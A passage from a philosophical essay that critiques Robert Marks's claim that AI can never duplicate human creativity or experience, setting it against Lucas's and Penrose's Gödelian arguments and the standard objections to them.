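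Forming hypotheses is harder than sorting names, but algorithms can do some of it. Around 1980 Pat Langley's program BACON took the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods, tried products and ratios of them, and arrived at Kepler's third law. Langley had chosen the quantities, which was a large part of the work, but the program carried out the step that the method leaves open.

Marks could make a better argument for premise 3 from a result he already uses, but it would need people to succeed at a task that no algorithm can do, and there is no sign that they do. The result is that no algorithm can find the shortest program that produces a file for every file. If the best hypothesis is the shortest program that reproduces the data, then no algorithm can always find it. Scientists can't always find it either. They look for a hypothesis that is good enough, and often settle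 for a bad one for centuries.

### What behaviour can prove

A more general objection applies to anything people write, say or make. Every finite record of behaviour has an algorithm that reproduces it, because a program can simply contain the record. For example, a program could store everything Newton wrote and print it out, even though it couldn't do physics.

A human life is finite, and if a person can tell apart only finitely many situations, then a vast table could list a response to every possible sequence of them. For Newton, the table would include what he would have written in other circumstances. Nobody could build it, but that doesn't affect whether the responses are computable. So no test of behaviour can prove that a person does something non-computable.

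This doesn't show that people are algorithms, since a table of Newton's responses wouldn't explain how he thought of them. Behaviour can still be evidence. If somebody answered thousands of very hard halting questions, and proofs later confirmed every answer, it would be reasonable to suspect a non-algorithmic process. But Marks concedes that people can't do this.

This fits Rapaport's view that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove any part of thinking non-computable. He claims there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail, but he doesn't claim to have proved that all cognition is computable. His opponent in the planned debate book is Bringsjord, co-inventor of the Lovelace test.

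Marks also seems to feel the need for a proof. In *Salvo* he starts from the intuition that no code could duplicate love or compassion, and asks whether he can put it "on solid ground". He then turns to Rice's theorem, which gives him a solid example of something non-computable, but the example is about analysing programs, not love or compassion.

### Mimicry, jobs and danger

Marks accepts that machines may imitate qualities they can't have. He could write a program that announces "I love you!" and draws a smiley face, but the computer would feel nothing. This distinction between mimicking and duplicating works well for feelings but less well for tasks. Rapaport points out that a program that composes in the style of Bach is writing music, good or bad, rather than simulating the writing of it.

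Marks also says that AI will never replace physicians, attorneys, military strategists or design engineers, and repeated the claim about physicians and attorneys in a January 2026 letter that called language models "incredible" and "disruptive". But whether a machine can do a physician's job is a separate question from whether it has an inner life. A machine with no feelings could replace a physician if it diagnosed and treated patients as well as one. Some patients would want a doctor who cares about them, and the law may require a person who can be held responsible. Those are good reasons to keep human doctors, but they don't follow from the limits of algorithms.

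Marks lists travel agents and tollbooth attendants among the jobs that AI has largely taken over. The people who did those jobs could experience the taste of a lemon, but that ability didn't protect their jobs. On medicine, he cites the unsafe and incorrect advice that Watson gave doctors on treating cancer. That is a fair criticism of Watson, but one product's failure doesn't show that every later one must fail.

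Stephen Hawking warned that AI might redesign itself ever faster and supersede humanity. Marks replies that AI can't create superintelligent AI because creativity is non-algorithmic. In his 2019 talk, he said that software will never write software better than itself. Mind Matters' *Forget the Hype, “Thinking Machines” Can’t Replace Humans* (2022) presents another of his talks, "AI Apocalypse", as a sceptical response to the popular worry.

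This conclusion is again about performance, and his argument doesn't support it. A program can generate variants of another program, test them and keep the best, much as his own search did with the dweebs' rules. That may be too slow to produce anything like what Hawking feared, but it isn't impossible in the way solving the halting problem is. A machine also wouldn't need feelings or understanding to redesign itself or do harm.

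Marks warns that AI's lack of common sense can be dangerous, as with Watson's cancer advice, and in 2025 he sat on a conference panel about preventing the misuse of language models. Both concerns are consistent with his premises, because neither danger requires a machine to have a mind.

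## How the argument differs from Lucas's and Penrose's

J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. They claimed that, for any machine, people can do some mathematics that the machine can't. Marks makes no such claim, so the standard objections to Lucas and Penrose mostly don't apply to his argument. But without that claim, he also lacks the direct support that the theorem would give him if their arguments worked.

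### Lucas's argument

Lucas presented "Minds, Machines and Gödel" to a philosophical society in 1959 and published it in 1961. His opponent is the mechanist, who thinks that the mind is a machine. The argument goes like this:

1. Take any machine that the mechanist proposes as a model of the mind. Suppose that it is consistent and can do elementary arithmetic.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are those of some formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, G, which the machine can't prove.
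3. We can see that G is true, because G amounts to the claim that the machine can't prove it.
4. So we can do something that the machine can't, and it isn't an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so the mind isn't a machine.

If the mechanist gives the machine G as an extra axiom, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. He claims only that he can find a truth that the mechanist's chosen machine can't prove, whichever machine that is, not that he can beat every machine at once.

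Batzoglou (2021) points out in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* that Gödel's proof is itself an algorithm. Given a formal system, it outputs a sentence that is either true and unprovable in the system, or false and provable. Finding the sentence therefore takes no special insight, and a second machine could do this part of Lucas's work. Lucas would still have to know whether the sentence is true, which depends on whether the system is consistent.

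### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Hilary Putnam attacked step 3 in 1960. We can prove only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. The machine can't prove its own consistency, but perhaps we can't prove it either. Peano arithmetic has a few simple axioms that most mathematicians trust, but a machine that modelled everything a mathematician does might have millions of rules, and nobody could tell by looking whether they ever lead to a contradiction.

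Lucas answered that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine would prove even that 0 = 1 and so would fail as a model of a mind. But if Lucas can rely on that assurance, the mechanist can also add it to the machine as an axiom. The result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas needs a new assurance that this machine is consistent.

The new assurance doesn't follow from the old one. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent yields a consistent system. But this new system proves that it is itself inconsistent, so adding the true statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction. Cheng calls it an illusion that consistency alone lets one keep adding such statements for ever. A stronger property, 1-consistency, is enough. It is the extra assumption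 that Gödel originally made, restricted to properties that a calculation can check.

Lucas can't be following a mechanical rule either. Cheng presents a short proof of this result, which is due to Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose that a mechanical rule gives, for every consistent machine, a statement that the machine doesn't produce. Some machine, M, produces exactly the statements that the rule gives. If M were consistent, the rule would give a statement that M doesn't produce, which is impossible because M produces all of the rule's statements. So M is inconsistent, and anyone who used such a rule to refute machines would eventually contradict himself. This happens because no algorithm can tell all the inconsistent machines from the consistent ones, so the rule also gives statements for some inconsistent machines, and those statements may be false.

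Lucas could say that he uses judgement rather than a rule. Perhaps he does, but that is what he set out to prove.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had already given a different reply in a 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem applies only to machines that never contradict themselves. People contradict themselves, so a machine that modelled them accurately would too, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

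Lucas thought human inconsistency was more like a malfunction than like the inconsistency of a formal system. People who notice a contradiction withdraw one of the statements, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement. But a machine can also withdraw statements.

Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, considers a machine that can assert a statement and retract it later. A statement counts as part of the machine's final output if the machine asserts it and never retracts it. For example, it can assert that each polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, search for solutions, and retract an assertion whenever it finds one. The assertions that survive are exactly the true ones, which no ordinary algorithm can list. The same method works for the halting problem if the machine asserts that each program runs forever and retracts the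 assertion when the program stops. But nobody can tell in general which assertions will survive.

Gödel's original theorem doesn't cover this kind of output, so Turing's reply succeeds against the argument as Lucas stated it. But Savelyev proves a similar theorem that does cover it. If the surviving statements are 1-consistent and imply Peano arithmetic, a particular true statement of arithmetic can't be proved from them. Lucas could base his argument on this theorem instead, but he would then have to know that the surviving statements are 1-consistent. He would therefore face a version of Putnam's objection that is harder to answer.

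### Being a machine without knowing which

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that even if people were perfectly consistent, Lucas's argument would show at most that nobody can know of a particular machine both that it is sound and that it is their own mind. A person might still be a machine without knowing which one, just as you can know that somebody in a village is the oldest without knowing who it is.

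Logicians have since made this precise. Cheng describes a formal theory of an idealised mathematician who has no limits of time or memory, knows only truths, and knows whatever follows from them. William Reinhardt proved that, in this theory, the mathematician can't know of any particular machine that it is equivalent to her mind. But he also proved that the theory is consistent with her being equivalent to some machine. Timothy Carlson showed that she could even know that she is equivalent to a machine, as long as she doesn't know which one.

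It seems too demanding to require a mechanist to name the machine, though a defender of Lucas could complain that mechanism is empty otherwise. Nobody can write out the program of a human brain today, and this would be true whether or not it has one.

### Penrose's two arguments

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied Gödel's theorem to mathematicians as a community. If they all used one algorithm to judge what is true, they could never recognise that algorithm as sound, because they would then see the truth of its Gödel sentence. Penrose found this hard to believe, since mathematicians convince each other by steps that anyone can check. But Benacerraf's point still applies, because people can recognise that each step is right without knowing all the rules that make them accept it, much as they can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to write a grammar.

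Penrose's 1994 book, *Shadows of the Mind*, contains an argument designed to avoid this problem. Let F be a machine that proves exactly the statements that a certain mathematician could ever be certain of. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I am certain only of things that are true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the supposition that I am F. If the supposition is correct, everything that F′ proves is true as well.
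4. So F′ is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true.
5. I have just worked this out from the supposition that I am F. If I am F, then F′ can work out anything that I can from the same supposition. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Here the mathematician infers F's soundness from her trust in herself, so nobody has to inspect F. Since F could be any machine, it doesn't help the mechanist to object that the mathematician doesn't know which machine she is.

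David Chalmers objected in 1995 that her trust in herself leads to a contradiction by itself. A simplified version of his objection uses the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence." If she were certain of it, it would be true, and she would not be certain of it. So she will never be certain of it, which is what the sentence states. But she has now proved it, so she is certain of it. This contradiction doesn't depend on supposing that she is F, so Penrose can't use the contradiction in his own argument to reject that supposition.

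Penrose can't avoid the problem by restricting her certainty to plain arithmetic, where sentences about certainty don't arise, because his argument needs the sentence "I am F", which isn't a statement of plain arithmetic. The argument therefore needs a theory of truth that covers sentences about knowledge and truth, and logicians disagree about how such a theory should work. Peter Koellner tried one based on Solomon Feferman's. Cheng reports that the resulting system is consistent, that Penrose's argument fails in it, and that the system neither proves nor refutes that the mind is a machine. This doesn't settle the matter, because another theory of truth might give a different result. But an argument that depends on which theory of truth we choose is much less certain than Gödel's theorem.

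According to Cheng, most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. A person can also doubt AI without accepting these arguments. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that neural networks will never amount to general intelligence at any scale, but includes an appendix against the Gödelian argument.

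### Gödel's either/or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his own theorem: either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He allowed that both might be true. The mind is again idealised, with unlimited time and no lapses.

The reasoning assumes that every arithmetical statement such a mind could prove is true. If no machine produces exactly the statements the mind could prove, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine does produce them, then by the incompleteness theorem some arithmetical truth is not among them. The mind can't prove this truth, and it can't refute it either, because it proves only true statements.

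Gödel himself believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is unsolvable for it. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic can prove it, third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. He thought that people's ability to find new axioms showed a creative power that no machine has, but he admitted that he couldn't prove it. Cheng notes a consensus that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are unsolvable for it, but no compelling evidence about which part is true.

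Marks opens chapter 10 with a short version of Gödel's either/or, in which either mathematics is "too big for the human mind" or the mind is more than a machine. His concession that people can't solve the halting problem favours the first option, although the either/or looks like support for his view. If people couldn't solve the problem even with unlimited time and no mistakes, some program would run for ever without their being able to find this out. Since halting questions can be put as statements about whole numbers, mathematics would then be too big for the human mind, and Gödel's either/or would give no reason to think that the mind is more than a machine.

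Marks could say that he meant only real people, who get tired and die. But then he would have to leave open the possibility that an idealised person could decide whether any given program halts. Lucas and Penrose believed something close to this, and Marks would need an argument for it.

### Where Marks stands

| | Lucas | Penrose | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can do that machines can't | See that a given machine's Gödel sentence is true | Understand mathematics in a way that no algorithm captures | Experience, understand and create |
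| What the theorem contributes | A truth that the machine can't prove | A contradiction from "I am F" | Proof that some tasks are not algorithmic, whether or not people can do them |
| What he must assume about people | They can tell that the machine is consistent | They can trust all their own mathematical certainties | Their experience, understanding and creativity are not algorithmic |
| Which objection bites | Putnam's: they know only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent | Chalmers's: this trust is contradictory even without a machine | The theorem gives no support to the assumption about people |

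Putnam's objection doesn't apply to Marks's argument, which doesn't require anyone to know that a machine is consistent. Turing's objection doesn't apply either, since someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic can still taste a lemon. Benacerraf's point does apply to creativity, since an inventor's flashes of genius might come from an algorithm that the inventor doesn't know about.

Avoiding these objections means that Marks can't use mathematics, which is Lucas's and Penrose's main example of something people can do and machines can't. He holds that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic. In a 2018 Mind Matters article about Penrose, *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable*, he similarly writes that mathematics is "algorithmically constructed" from logic and axioms.

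In a fixed system, an algorithm can find proofs as well as check them, so it would not help Marks to reply that checking a proof is algorithmic but finding one takes creativity. As Batzoglou observes, a program can try every possible proof. It would be hopelessly slow but would eventually find any proof that exists. If anything in mathematical discovery is non-computable, it must be the choice of new axioms, which is where Gödel looked for it. To show that no algorithm could make those choices, Marks would need something like Lucas's or Penrose's argument, and would have to answer the objections to it.

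### Penrose as an ally

Marks often cites Penrose in support, but the two reach the same conclusion by different arguments. In the radio interview that Mind Matters republished in 2022, Marks said that Penrose "agrees with me" that something in people is non-computable, and that *The Emperor's New Mind* had influenced him a lot. In chapter 6 of his book, he criticises Stephen Hawking for warning about AI, apparently without considering Penrose's work. Marks describes *The Emperor's New Mind* as making a case for "the non-computable nature of creativity", but Penrose's case rests on mathematical understanding.

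Marks and Penrose also differ about materialism. Marks said in the interview that a materialist has "no other place to go" than to expect machines that match people in everything. His book calls Penrose a materialist, but Penrose does not expect such machines, because he thinks physics itself contains something non-computable.

This is the purpose of the microtubule proposal that Penrose developed with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose already believed that the brain does something non-computable, and the proposal is a guess about where, not evidence for the Gödelian argument. Marks's complaint that quantum events would supply only useless random bits is fair if standard quantum theory is right, but Penrose hopes for a new theory in which the outcomes are neither random nor computable. The main difficulty is that nobody has such a theory. In the 2018 article, Marks called the proposal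 "a controversial, largely unexplored conjecture".

### Bringsjord and Ewert

Marks also knows that the Gödelian argument has problems. An endnote to chapter 6 reports that Selmer Bringsjord accepts Penrose's conclusion but sees weaknesses in his argument for it, including a use of the incompleteness theorem that Gödel wouldn't have approved. Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas offered a replacement in "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds" (2004). A hypercomputer is a device, such as a halting oracle, that can do more than any Turing machine. In outline, they argue that every Turing machine faces some halting questions that it couldn't possibly answer but a person possibly could, so a person isn't a Turing machine.

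This would suit Marks better than Penrose's argument does, because it doesn't require anyone to have solved the halting problem. The weak point is the claim that a person could answer the questions. If people are Turing machines, they couldn't, even if we can easily imagine it. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water that contains no hydrogen, but no such water could exist. A mechanist therefore has no reason to grant the claim.

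Contrary to Marks, Winston Ewert, one of his textbook co-authors, argues that an algorithm can model how people solve problems. Ewert makes this argument in a chapter of *Minding the Brain* (2023), which Marks edited with Angus Menuge and Brian Krouse. If Ewert is right, Marks can still say that no algorithm experiences the taste of a lemon, but he can no longer say that only people can solve problems. Problem-solving includes most of the inventions and discoveries that he gives as examples of creativity.
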